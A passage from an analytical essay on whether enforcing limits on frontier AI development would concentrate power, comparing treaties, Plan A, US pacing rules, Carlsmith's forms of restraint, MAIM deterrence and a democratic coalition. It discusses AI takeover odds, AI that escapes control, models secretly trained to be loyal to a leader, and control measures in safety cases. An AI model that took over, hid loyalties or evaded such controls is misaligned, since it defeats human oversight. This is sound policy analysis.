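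Nuclear power is an even closer comparison, because states want it and accept inspections to get it. Inspectors can rely on reactors needing uranium. Encryption, Leicht's example of a technology that was too hard to contain, needs only mathematics and software. Frontier AI needs physical hardware, much as a reactor needs uranium, but its methods are mathematics and software, like those of encryption.

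The case for limited powers is therefore strongest for chip factories and large data centers, and much weaker for restrictions on research. There are few of these facilities, their owners are mostly large companies, and a 60-megawatt building is hard to hide even when commercial demand is high.

The case for this view has also weakened since the draft appeared. Scher and colleagues judged that running the AI systems of August 2025 could not do much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They warned that once AI could automate a substantial part of AI development, governments would need more invasive controls on how people use existing models. Amodei says AI systems now do part of that development work.

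In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project notes another difference between nuclear weapons and superintelligence. A president can't use nuclear weapons to become a dictator at home, because threatening to bomb one's own cities wouldn't help much in a political struggle. Superintelligence would be useful in almost any struggle, including a domestic one. Kokotajlo takes this as a reason for Americans to want a deal. But it also means that the enforcers of an AI treaty, unlike nuclear inspectors, would control access to something that could help them rule.

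### What an unrestrained race would do

The second argument for this view is that leaving AI development alone would concentrate power even more. In the conference version of their treaty, Scher and colleagues argue that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed orders, perhaps one to ten people would control it, with little public oversight. They consider this a far greater authoritarian risk than their treaty. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), by Kokotajlo and five co-authors, describes a similar outcome in which a tiny group, or one person, would command the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. The AIs would offer them various plans, some of which would amount to taking over the world.

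In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre sees only four ways the AI race could end: an agreement or outside force stops it, one side wins, the competitors destroy each other's ability to continue, or several reach superintelligence at about the same time. Being first isn't enough to win, because the others would soon have the same technology. The winner would also have to stop them, perhaps by cyberattack or military force. Rival governments, some of which have nuclear weapons, would expect this.

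On this view, an AI race would also require enforcement, because the winner would have to impose a development limit on everyone else, without a treaty to restrain it or a council to hear complaints. This is a strong reply to critics who compare an enforcement agency with a world where nobody has such power.

The reply depends on how large the winner's lead is and how quickly the winner can use it. *AI 2040* does not predict a large lead, so the danger is that self-improving AI turns a lead of a few months into a decisive advantage. If AI spreads through the economy slowly, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, a lead that short might bring little more than extra sales. Aguirre thinks a close race would end in war or in humans losing control, which would be terrible but would not necessarily leave a small group in charge. Alexander describes one company coming to dominate AI as Google dominates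 search, and collecting the income that now goes to the world's workers. This would not require a sudden takeover, but governments might have time to use competition law against it.

### Plan A

*AI 2040* recommends Plan A through a fictional history in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to prevent a rapid, self-accelerating rise in AI capabilities, and delay superintelligence until 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal. The plan has no global regulator, so each country regulates its own companies while the others check that it does. According to 80,000 Hours, about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centers that countries could declare.

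The plan protects against abuse mainly by having companies publish their training methods and what happens in their research data centers, while customers' conversations stay private. Outsiders could then look for signs that a company or a president had secretly trained AI systems to be loyal to them. Competitors could also copy the methods and catch up. In the plan's forecast for 2035, about ten companies have at least a quarter of the leader's compute, spread over three to six countries. If the agreement collapsed, the United States and China could each destroy the data centers the other had built since signing it. Some would have remote kill switches, and others would be in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that destroying them would be less likely to start a war.

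The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked Kokotajlo whether public scrutiny would stop a president who wanted to be a dictator. "Oh, I don't think it's enough," he replied. He would add payments to all citizens, honest AI advisers for voters and a ban on AI that is extraordinarily good at persuasion. Even then, he claims only that Plan A would leave power less concentrated than the alternatives his team considered. He does not promise that power would be less concentrated than it is today. His team puts the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5 to 20 percent.

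Kokotajlo's proposal for "privacy-preserving auditing" fits badly with the claim that limits need little new power. A government would send an AI agent to search a person's data, answer one permitted question, such as whether the person is a terrorist, and then delete itself. Kokotajlo argues that this could replace the mass data collection that governments already do. Rodriguez worried that a would-be dictator would find a way around the privacy protections. A simpler abuse would be to change the question and have the agent look for members of the opposition. The chip agreement doesn't need this tool, so a government could adopt Plan A without it.

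Other objections concern who would hold power under the agreement. In the scenario, a training practice is banned everywhere if most nations, weighted by their bargaining power, consider it unsafe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that transparency would then mainly help strong countries decide where to apply force. A reader of the AI Futures Project's release post asked why the US government wouldn't take over the AI companies, since it has the legal authority and voters might approve. Plan A is meant to spread AI among many independent companies, which depends on governments choosing not to take them over.

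### Starting in one country

In August 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, members of the same group, published proposals for the United States alone in *How to pace the US frontier*. They say the government needs essentially no further preparation to require American companies to slow down. Their simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers.

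Another option would let development continue but require companies to use, for example, 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25 percent. They would have little reason to hide a commercial breakthrough where competitors could read it, so auditors would not have to judge whether a project was really about safety. The government could instead restrict the models that companies use to automate AI research, perhaps to those that finished training at least nine months earlier.

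All of these rules rely on things auditors can measure, such as compute use or a model's age, which makes it harder for an official to favor one company over another. They are also crude, because they would slow safe and dangerous work alike. Lifland and colleagues would prefer to limit the danger itself, for example by allowing each company to create less than a 1 percent risk per month of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Several independent assessors would estimate the risk, but no instrument can measure it, and an official who influenced the assessors could have them put a friendly company at 0.9 percent and its rival at 1.1 percent. The group concedes that this option is less robust to a malicious or incompetent government.

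## The view that it depends on the form of restraint

A company that postpones its next model and a government that bombs a foreign data center both restrain AI development, but only the government needs power over others to do it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks the danger of concentrated power depends heavily on such differences. In the March 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith supports serious work on restraint but calls concentrated power his "most salient concern" about it.

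### Why prepare to slow down

Carlsmith's case for restraint is mostly that researchers need time to learn how to make each generation of AI safe before developers build the next one. If they run out of time, humanity could lose control permanently. AI systems may do most of this research, but they will still need time. Some opponents of restraint admit that humanity might survive only by slowing down. Carlsmith says their position amounts to "our plan is to die" in those scenarios.

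He wants governments and companies to be able to slow AI development if the evidence of danger gets stronger, which he calls "building the brakes," but he doesn't ask for an immediate halt. He also thinks advocates should be willing to abandon a particular plan if its downsides turn out to be too great, even if much misalignment risk remains. He disagrees with those who would give up technical safety research and campaign only for a ban.

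Rival states might restrain themselves voluntarily, or somebody might have to force them. Carlsmith argues that the incentives are not necessarily as bad as people assume. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50 percent if a country rushes to superintelligence while its rival holds back, 60 percent if the rival gets there first, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Suppose the country values a world under its own leadership at 100, a world under its rival's at 40, a shared one at 70 and extinction at 0. If the rival is rushing, getting there first is worth 50 (half of 100) and letting the rival win is worth only 16 (40 percent of 40), so the country does better to rush. But if the rival holds back, rushing is still worth 50 and holding back is worth 63 (90 percent of 70), so the country does better to hold back too.

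This country should race only if its rival does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. The result depends on the values assigned to the outcomes, though. If the country thinks its rival's rule would be as bad as extinction, and therefore values a shared world at only 50, holding back is worth 45 and it will race regardless. Carlsmith adds that leaders may be wrong about the risk. Still, an agreement that both sides want needs less force to uphold it, so it matters whether governments give up on cooperation too early.

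### From dropping out to military dominance

Carlsmith gives no scores, but his comments roughly rank the forms of restraint by how much they concentrate power. The mildest is for one developer to drop out of the race. This requires no inspectors or authority over anyone, and the developer can keep publishing safety research for others to use. Its weakness is that the other developers carry on.

A developer with a comfortable lead could instead use some of it to work on safety, which Carlsmith calls burning a lead. Anthropic's postponement of its next training run, which Amodei announced in November, is a modest example. Burning a lead worries Carlsmith a little more, because a developer has to race to get one and may be tempted to use it to hold others back. It also gives the developer no more time than the lead itself.

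Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about domestic regulation, at least compared with international agreements, because governments exist partly to solve problems that competing companies cannot solve alone. He thinks a company whose mistake could kill everyone should have to make at least as detailed a case for safety as the builder of a nuclear power plant, and that it should be illegal for the company to go ahead until a neutral third party has approved.

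International agreements are more worrying, since they have to withstand enormous commercial and military incentives to cheat. Carlsmith expects the necessary institutions to be more elaborate and intrusive than existing arms control, with unprecedented risks of abuse. He is even more concerned about agreements that merge all frontier development into one project, such as a new Manhattan Project or a multinational "CERN for AI." Whoever ran the project would control both the rules and the most powerful AI.

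Carlsmith is most concerned about plans in which one country or coalition gains overwhelming military superiority, perhaps with the help of AI, and imposes restraint on everyone else. He gives the example of the "entente" that Amodei proposed in 2024. A coalition of democracies would secure the chip supply chain, keep key equipment from its adversaries and build a strong military advantage. It would also share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, in the hope that even non-democracies would eventually join. Amodei did not design this mainly for AI safety, but the coalition could use the same power to enforce a limit on AI development.

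For Carlsmith, a democratic coalition doesn't settle the matter. *AI for AI safety*, an earlier essay in the same series, lists ways that AI could help with restraint. The last is using AI in the armed forces that enforce a limit, which Carlsmith calls "one of the scariest applications" in a footnote. In another essay, he notes that if governments could already halt AI development but lack the political will, it is unclear how much AI labor would help. In that case, better enforcement tools could make governments more powerful without producing any restraint.

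This ranking covers only the power that restraint gives to the people who impose it. Carlsmith also worries that democracies will slow down while authoritarian states don't, and that one of those states will then gain lasting military and economic dominance. Domestic regulation carries the most risk of this. To avoid it, an August 2026 plan from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, combines pacing automated AI research with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which are meant to extend the American lead. A longer lead would make it safer for American companies to slow down, but it would also move the world somewhat closer to the single dominant power that Carlsmith fears most.

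### A regulator that owns no AI

Carlsmith isn't very worried that domestic regulation would concentrate power, because the body that decides whether development can proceed doesn't have to own the technology. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft without building any, and the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs without making them. Several companies can still compete, experiment and keep trade secrets from each other. Carlsmith is partly answering the policy writer Dean Ball, whom he reads as arguing that restraint leads to centralization because researchers have to build AI to learn how to make it safe. Aircraft makers also learn by building and testing, but governments regulate them without merging them.

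The separation also answers Karpf's objection to industry self-regulation. Karpf notes that Anthropic boasts of a potential market of $30 trillion, whereas a government office has no product to sell.

But formal independence isn't enough if the regulator relies on the companies to tell it what is safe. The FAA has long let aircraft makers' employees do part of its certification work, which was heavily criticized after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. An AI regulator would be tempted to do the same, since most of the people who understand frontier models work for their developers. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. Fist and Khan write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the institute has also proposed a staff of 184, some of whom they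 would send to work inside the companies.

Another difference from aviation is that the state wants to use the product. A government gains nothing by grounding a passenger plane, but its intelligence agencies may still have access to a powerful model that it keeps off the market. Carlsmith accepts that the power to decide what may go ahead could be worrying in itself, and answers that governments already hold this power over new technologies. They do, but few of those technologies could help officials hack an opponent or replace a reluctant civil servant. Separating the regulator from the developers would therefore protect people better if the law also separated it from the agencies that use AI.

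None of this carries over easily to rival states. Within a country, companies can submit to an authority above them, but no such authority exists above the United States and China. If an international body were set up, each side would suspect that some of its staff worked for the other. Creating an authority above both states, with a world government's monopoly on force, might lower misalignment risk, but Carlsmith doubts that it would be desirable. The International Atomic Energy Agency is only a partial model, because its inspectors never have to decide whether a country's next weapon is safe enough to build.

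### Approving the next step without giving away secrets

An agreement that only banned things might not need a neutral judge. Carlsmith thinks a workable agreement must also be able to greenlight further development, because governments are more likely to accept limits they can later relax, and because he doubts a worldwide halt could last for decades. He has in mind a series of checkpoints, each with its own safety standard, rather than one long pause after which the race resumes.

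At each checkpoint, the developer would submit a safety case, which Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) define in *Safety Cases* as a structured rationale for believing that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They say the developer could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, or that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, they add, the developer might defer to the judgment of credible AI advisers.

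These arguments probably expose very different amounts of secret information. Outsiders can learn a lot about what a model cannot do by giving it tasks. To judge whether it is trustworthy, they would probably need to know how the developer trained it and what happens inside it, which competitors would also like to know. As models become more capable, fewer developers will be able to argue that their systems are too weak to be dangerous. Reviewers will then have to ask for more secret information, which will also be more valuable by then.

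If an American company sent the safety case for a new model to an international body for approval, reviewers secretly working for China could soon pass the company's training methods to Beijing. The American government would have to assume that China might have a hidden project using chips that inspectors had missed. Such a project would be short of compute, and more efficient methods are the best substitute for compute. Reviewing a careful project could therefore speed up a reckless one, which would shorten the time that the agreement could safely last. China would have the same worry about American spies when it submitted its own case.

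The countries could share all their research openly, so that there would be nothing left to steal. But the leading country would give up its advantage in methods and be in a worse position if the agreement later collapsed. Its security services would be hard to persuade. The countries could also drop greenlighting and stop AI development, which would avoid the problem for as long as all of them were willing to stay stopped.

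Technology might help, but it isn't ready. Fist and Khan hope that AI systems trusted by both countries could inspect sensitive material and report only the answer to an agreed question. They also mention power meters that would show what kind of work a data center is doing. They say that none of this technology is mature and that, even on an optimistic count, barely fifty people in the world work on it. They warn that without better tools, pacing AI could become "a euphemism for pausing" it. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more hopeful and disputes the common claim that a slowdown is unworkable because countries would refuse any monitoring that leaked trade secrets. Even if it is right, judging whether the next large model would be safe is much harder than checking that a data center isn't training one. A power meter might help with that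 check, but it can't show what goals a model has.

A dominant country would have less of a secrecy problem. It could forbid its rivals from developing frontier AI, and it could review its own projects without showing anyone else the results. A single merged project would have no competing members to keep secrets from. So the difficulty of approving AI development cooperatively pushes governments towards the arrangements that concentrate power most.

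### The trade in numbers

Carlsmith does not calculate whether restraint reduces misalignment risk more than it increases the risk of concentrated power. A simple model with invented probabilities shows what the answer depends on.

Suppose that if countries race, there is a 20 percent chance that AI takes over and, if it doesn't take over, a 10 percent chance that a small group of people gains entrenched rule. An agreement on restraint lowers the chance of AI takeover to 12 percent, but raises the chance of entrenched rule if there is no takeover to 15 percent. People can only rule if AI hasn't taken over, so the overall chance of entrenched rule is the chance of avoiding takeover multiplied by 10 percent in a race, or by 15 percent under the agreement.

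| | AI takeover | Entrenched human rule | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 20% | 80% × 10% = 8% | 72% |
| Restraint | 12% | 88% × 15% = 13.2% | 74.8% |

Restraint reduces the risk of takeover by 8 percentage points and increases the risk of entrenched rule by 5.2 points. It is therefore the better choice unless entrenched rule is more than about 1.5 times as bad as takeover (8 ÷ 5.2). Most people would probably say that dictatorship is less bad than extinction, since its victims are alive and might one day be free. But a takeover might not kill everyone, and a dictator with loyal AI could make life terrible for a very long time. Carlsmith leaves this comparison open, though he doubts that anyone can safely ignore permanent authoritarianism.

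The result changes considerably if racing is itself likely to concentrate power. The Institute for Progress warns that automated research could give a leading company far better models internally than the public can use, which could bring it a large economic advantage or special strength in hacking and persuasion. It calls these risks speculative. Suppose they raise the chance of entrenched rule under racing to 15 percent, the same as under restraint. The overall probability of entrenched rule under racing is then 80% × 15% = 12 percent, only 1.2 points lower than the 13.2 percent under restraint. Entrenched rule would have to be about 6.7 times as bad as takeover for racing to be better. The 1.2-point difference arises because restraint prevents some takeovers and a few of the futures it saves then fall under human rulers, not because of anything the enforcers do.

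Different forms of restraint would change these risks by different amounts. Suppose domestic regulation lowers the takeover risk only from 20 to 17 percent, but raises the chance of entrenched rule, if no takeover happens, from 10 to 11 percent. The takeover risk falls by 3 points and the overall chance of entrenched rule rises by about 1.1, so regulation is better than racing unless entrenched rule is more than about 2.7 times as bad as takeover. Suppose instead that a dominant military power lowers the takeover risk to 8 percent, but raises the conditional chance of entrenched rule to 30 percent. The takeover risk then falls by 12 points and the overall chance of entrenched rule rises by 19.6, so this form of restraint would be worth having only if entrenched rule were less than about 0.6 times as bad as takeover.

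A form of restraint may be better than racing and still not be the best one available. If entrenched rule is 1.4 times as bad as takeover, the international agreement is better than racing, but domestic regulation is better than either. This result would be weaker if countries combined the two forms, as they might in practice, or if domestic regulation achieved very little because other countries kept racing.

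### What the model leaves out

The model treats every case of entrenched rule as permanent, but some abuses of a restraint system might end with the next election. If such cases made up 3 of the 5.2 points lost to restraint and did comparatively little harm, the lasting loss would be 2.2 points, and the break-even ratio would rise from 1.5 to about 3.6. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date, which might make abuses more likely to end.

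The model also leaves out how long restraint lasts. Carlsmith estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1 percent a year. If safe superintelligence would remove that risk, a five-year delay adds roughly half a percentage point of risk, which is small beside the 8 points gained in the example. About 0.75 percent of the world's population would also die during each year of delay, and superintelligence might have greatly extended their lives. Counting only the interests of people alive today, Nick Bostrom concluded in 2026 that a delay of a few years at most would usually be worthwhile. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations and thinks that at least a few years of delay would probably be worthwhile, and perhaps many more. On his figures, continued delay makes sense while it reduces misalignment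 risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. However, the background risk could rise during a pause if existing AI makes it easier to create biological weapons.

Longer restraint also gives people more chances to abuse the system. If there were a 1 percent chance each year that somebody permanently captured the enforcement agency, the chance would be about 5 percent over five years and 18 percent over twenty. Carlsmith thinks restraint could instead lower the risk by giving societies time to adapt their checks and balances before AI becomes more powerful. But he expects extra time to help less reliably here than in safety research. Researchers rarely lose knowledge, while the distribution of power can easily get worse during a pause, and it is harder to say when a society is ready. He thinks limits on compute could probably hold for a few years, but that decades of restraint would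 also require limits on algorithmic research, with surveillance that he finds frightening.

How long restraint has to last depends partly on what people do with the time. Carlsmith compares AI development to exploring a dark cave with patches of slime that release poison gas when touched. Safety research is a heat lamp that melts the slime, and restraint is the explorers' ability to stand still, which does little good if nobody is using the lamp. He would use the time mainly to have AI systems do safety research, which is much faster than relying on scarce human researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather use it to make humans intelligent enough to solve the problem. Carlsmith thinks the biological methods for this would probably take more than a decade, so the restraint system would have to keep all its powers for much longer.

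A pause could be most productive when AI can greatly speed up safety research but is still too weak to overpower humanity. *AI for AI safety* calls this a "sweet spot," although it might be very short or not exist. Waiting for it is also risky, because a developer that races ahead and promises to stop at the last moment may not stop. Earlier restraint would produce less research, but it could give governments practice at working together.

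If governments set up the whole system and researchers then make little progress, the trade-off looks much worse. Suppose the agreement in the first example lowers the takeover risk only from 20 to 18 percent, while the chance of entrenched rule if takeover is avoided still rises from 10 to 15 percent. Restraint would then reduce the chance of takeover by 2 points but raise the overall chance of entrenched rule by 4.3 points, so it would be worthwhile only if takeover were more than twice as bad as entrenched rule.

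## The view that rival states should keep each other in check

An international agreement on AI usually needs inspectors that every side trusts, and the United States and China may never agree on any. Two proposals rely on national power instead. In the first, rival states threaten to sabotage any AI project that could let its owner dominate them. In the second, a coalition of democracies gets far enough ahead in AI to set rules for everyone else.

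### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the sabotage proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear powers from attacking each other.

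Suppose the United States starts a crash program to build superintelligence. If American engineers lose control of it, China is in as much danger as everyone else. If they keep control, the United States may gain weapons that China cannot defend against. Either way, China has a strong reason to stop the project before it is finished, and American leaders who expect this have less reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues think the two countries are already in this position, even without a treaty. They hope that states will use the standoff to develop verification, and eventually build superintelligence slowly under joint supervision, with an agreed division of the benefits.

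The comparison with nuclear weapons only goes so far. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the nuclear case. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I a fixed cost that the attacker pays either way. Striking first makes sense only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

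If I is small enough to ignore and a strike has an even chance of working, the prize must be worth at least as much as the damage to justify the strike. If the chance is 1 percent, the prize must be worth at least 99 times as much, so each side can safely wait. Waiting is not safe in an AI race, because the loser has nothing to retaliate with and also suffers the catastrophe if the winner's AI escapes control.

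MAIM therefore replaces retaliation with prevention. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare it to American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear program, where the attack comes before the weapon exists. The threat of such an attack can deter a state only if four conditions hold.

### Seeing the project and being able to stop it

Each state must first be able to see what the other is building. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this fairly easy at present, because large data centers are visible from space and most AI companies have weak security. They also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections, so that rivals don't attack data centers that only serve customers. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this reasoning is circular, because a state needs transparency to know when to carry out its threat but is supposed to get that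 transparency by making the threat.

Without good visibility, a state may attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, gives an example of each. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. Or they might watch the chips and miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek needed much less hardware for its R1 model than American companies used for theirs, and the model's release in January 2025 surprised senior officials in Washington. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that governments can count missiles but not AI capability, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win.

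The project must also stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one and bring the cost of the whole project to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could interfere during construction. They want states to agree not to fortify data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses. They also recommend that AI developers protect their secrets against well-funded terrorists, but not against the best foreign intelligence services. It would be hard to persuade Congress to deliberately leave America's most valuable technology open to Chinese spies.

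If sabotage only delays a project, the threat of it may not deter a state from trying. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about AI, the American and Chinese teams often sabotage each other and carry on with their projects. Other critics at the research institute RAND say that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If sabotage works nine times out of ten, a state that tries for superintelligence still has a one in ten chance of dominance, compared with none if it holds back, so it has reason to try unless failure would leave it worse off than holding back.

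Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a failed attempt does leave a state worse off, because the state has to spend heavily on protecting its sites, which reveals its intentions and invites harsher measures. This seems right, but it changes what kind of deterrence MAIM is. Strategists distinguish between denial, which makes an action likely to fail, and punishment, which makes the actor regret it even if it succeeds. MIRI warns that MAIM would probably have to rely on punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and that this is more likely to escalate.

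AI could also remove a state's vulnerability to attack. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that whichever side reached superintelligence before being attacked could then block an attack. Deterrence could hold for years and fail in the few weeks when it mattered most, so a rival would have to attack early, while it could still succeed.

### Knowing when to act and where to stop

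To act early, states need a recognized threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the start of an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. They imagine 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if the overall speedup were only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year.

Developers are likely to approach this point gradually, though, and an outsider might not notice when the AI systems' share of the work goes from 90 percent to all of it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem", in which no single step is large enough to justify an attack. A developer can always deny having crossed the line, and its rival has to guess whether to act now or wait for better evidence.

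Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. They also say deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, but no rival has taken down the American power grid. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of compute. Those are easier to monitor, but the threat would then apply to nearly all frontier AI development, which would amount to enforcing a ban.

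Finally, states must be able to keep a confrontation limited. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and military strikes, and they want rivals to discuss it in advance so that neither mistakes a warning for the start of a war. They also want data centers to be far from cities and reckless regimes not to get large numbers of AI chips. Russia would be hard to fit into this scheme because it has little AI of its own to lose. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that such a country might prefer war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their models.

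If escalation can't be controlled, the threat may be too dangerous to carry out. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 American policy document left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might see American dominance as the smaller risk. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless computing, but they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba and that a visible intelligence explosion might frighten a government just as much. Mazarr fears "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race for most of this danger and say that an agreed escalation ladder would reduce it. They are probably right that a race without MAIM would be tense too, though publicly preparing to attack a rival's data centers could make it worse.

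In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China will come to expect near-total disempowerment if only the United States has superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that it takes action that delays American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. The estimates are rough, and the last two are linked, since China is more likely to act if it expects the United States to back down.

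### Power divided among rivals

For anyone worried about concentrated power, MAIM's best feature is that several governments that distrust each other can each stop an AI project, and none can exempt its own. No country should then get far enough ahead for a coup there to decide who rules the world, which is the outcome Forethought fears. If an American president seized the country's AI companies to rule alone, China could still disable their data centers. Plan A provides some of this protection by letting the United States and China destroy each other's new data centers if their agreement collapses.

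Checks between rival states protect those states from each other but do little for the people who live in them. A government needs large spying and hacking agencies to threaten its rivals, and it could also use them against opponents at home. An autocrat doesn't need superintelligence to automate the police, and foreign rivals would have little reason to interfere as long as his country stayed behind in the race to build it. Most countries also could not credibly threaten American or Chinese data centers, so they would depend on the great powers' restraint.

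To address the domestic problem, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state could give every citizen a key to a share of its compute, which only that person could activate or rent out. People whose labor was no longer needed could then withhold computing power as workers now withhold labor. The idea is appealing, but a government that issues the keys could presumably find a way to cancel them.

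### A coalition of democracies

Members of the entente that Amodei proposed in 2024 would try to gain the kind of lead that Hendrycks and colleagues want MAIM to prevent. They would use that lead to reward supporters and put pressure on adversaries. As more countries joined, the remaining ones would have less to gain by competing. If the coalition adopted a limit on AI development, it could make access to chips conditional on compliance.

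Amodei returned to the idea in 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Ojha writes in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that the coalition would coordinate AI development, chip access, export controls, safety standards and the defensive use of AI.

Its best defense on concentrated power is that somebody may gain a decisive lead whatever happens, and that elected governments are safer with one than dictators or companies. Voters can remove them, courts can overrule them, and coalition partners can object. A secure lead would also give them time to work on safety, which competitors in a close race don't have. Amodei doesn't assume that democracies will behave well without new laws. Ojha lists limits on autonomous weapons at home, stronger privacy protection and a right for citizens to use AI in dealing with the state. In January 2026, The Decoder reported that Amodei demanded that democracies use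 AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic enemies, and that he worried about too few "fingers on the button." That worry is close to Forethought's fear of rulers who no longer need anyone's cooperation.

### Who would check the coalition

These safeguards protect the coalition's own citizens. American voters can help remove a president who abuses the coalition's power, but Indonesian voters can't. When the US government cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's best models in 2026, it made no exception for citizens of allied democracies. Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, mocks Amodei for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies and objects to strengthening an American military that has recently invaded another country.

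Allies would have some leverage over the United States, which would struggle to maintain its lead without ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan. This leverage could last for years, but it would weaken as the United States made more of its own chips, which Hendrycks and colleagues recommend for security. Once the United States could do without its allies, they could object but not stop it. Nobody outside the coalition could stop it either if the coalition's military advantage were as large as Amodei hopes.

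Rival governments would expect this. They fear what *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls "trampling", in which the United States uses an AI-enabled advantage to threaten their country's survival. Delaney considers whether the United States could reassure them by training its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. This would be a real constraint if outsiders could verify it, but the US government may not want to accept it. Delaney also notes that a country certain to win a war might still prefer trade, because victory could be expensive.

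The coalition also has to race before it can be careful. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. A close race would leave the coalition little time to make its own AI safe, and elections cannot control a misaligned system. Amodei's newer plans partly address this because they include slowing American companies down and seeking verified agreements with authoritarian governments.

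### If both strategies are tried

The two proposals would interfere with each other. If MAIM works as its inventors expect, China will sabotage the entente's projects before the coalition secures its lead. The obvious American response, which Wildeford and Delaney describe, is to harden data centers, conceal progress and threaten massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not clearly riskier than MAIM without agreed rules. If this strategy succeeded, no rival could stop the coalition from dominating the world.

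Both strategies matter most if superintelligence arrives suddenly. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single breakthrough would let a country disarm its rivals. The United States and China could then promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, avoid falling far behind and make their societies harder to damage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller also favor resilience. These plans would give governments less power over foreign AI projects than either MAIM or the entente. But Frelinger and Mueller don't try to slow AI down, so safety researchers would have no more time than they have now.

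Rendall and colleagues observe that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If so, an American bid for dominance could start the race it was meant to win. They recommend that the United States instead work on AI safety, both alone and with China.

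## How much surveillance enforcement would need

Enforcing limits on AI development requires finding out who is building what, whether rival states sign a treaty, threaten each other's data centers or obey a dominant coalition. Enforcers could count the chips in large clusters, check what those chips are running, or monitor AI research itself. Counting chips intrudes on the fewest people but detects the least, and monitoring research could include reading private messages.

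### Counting chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which are standard Nvidia AI chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Each government would keep a register of the types, quantities and locations of chips in its larger clusters, and update it every 90 days. It would also give two weeks' notice before anyone moved AI chips.

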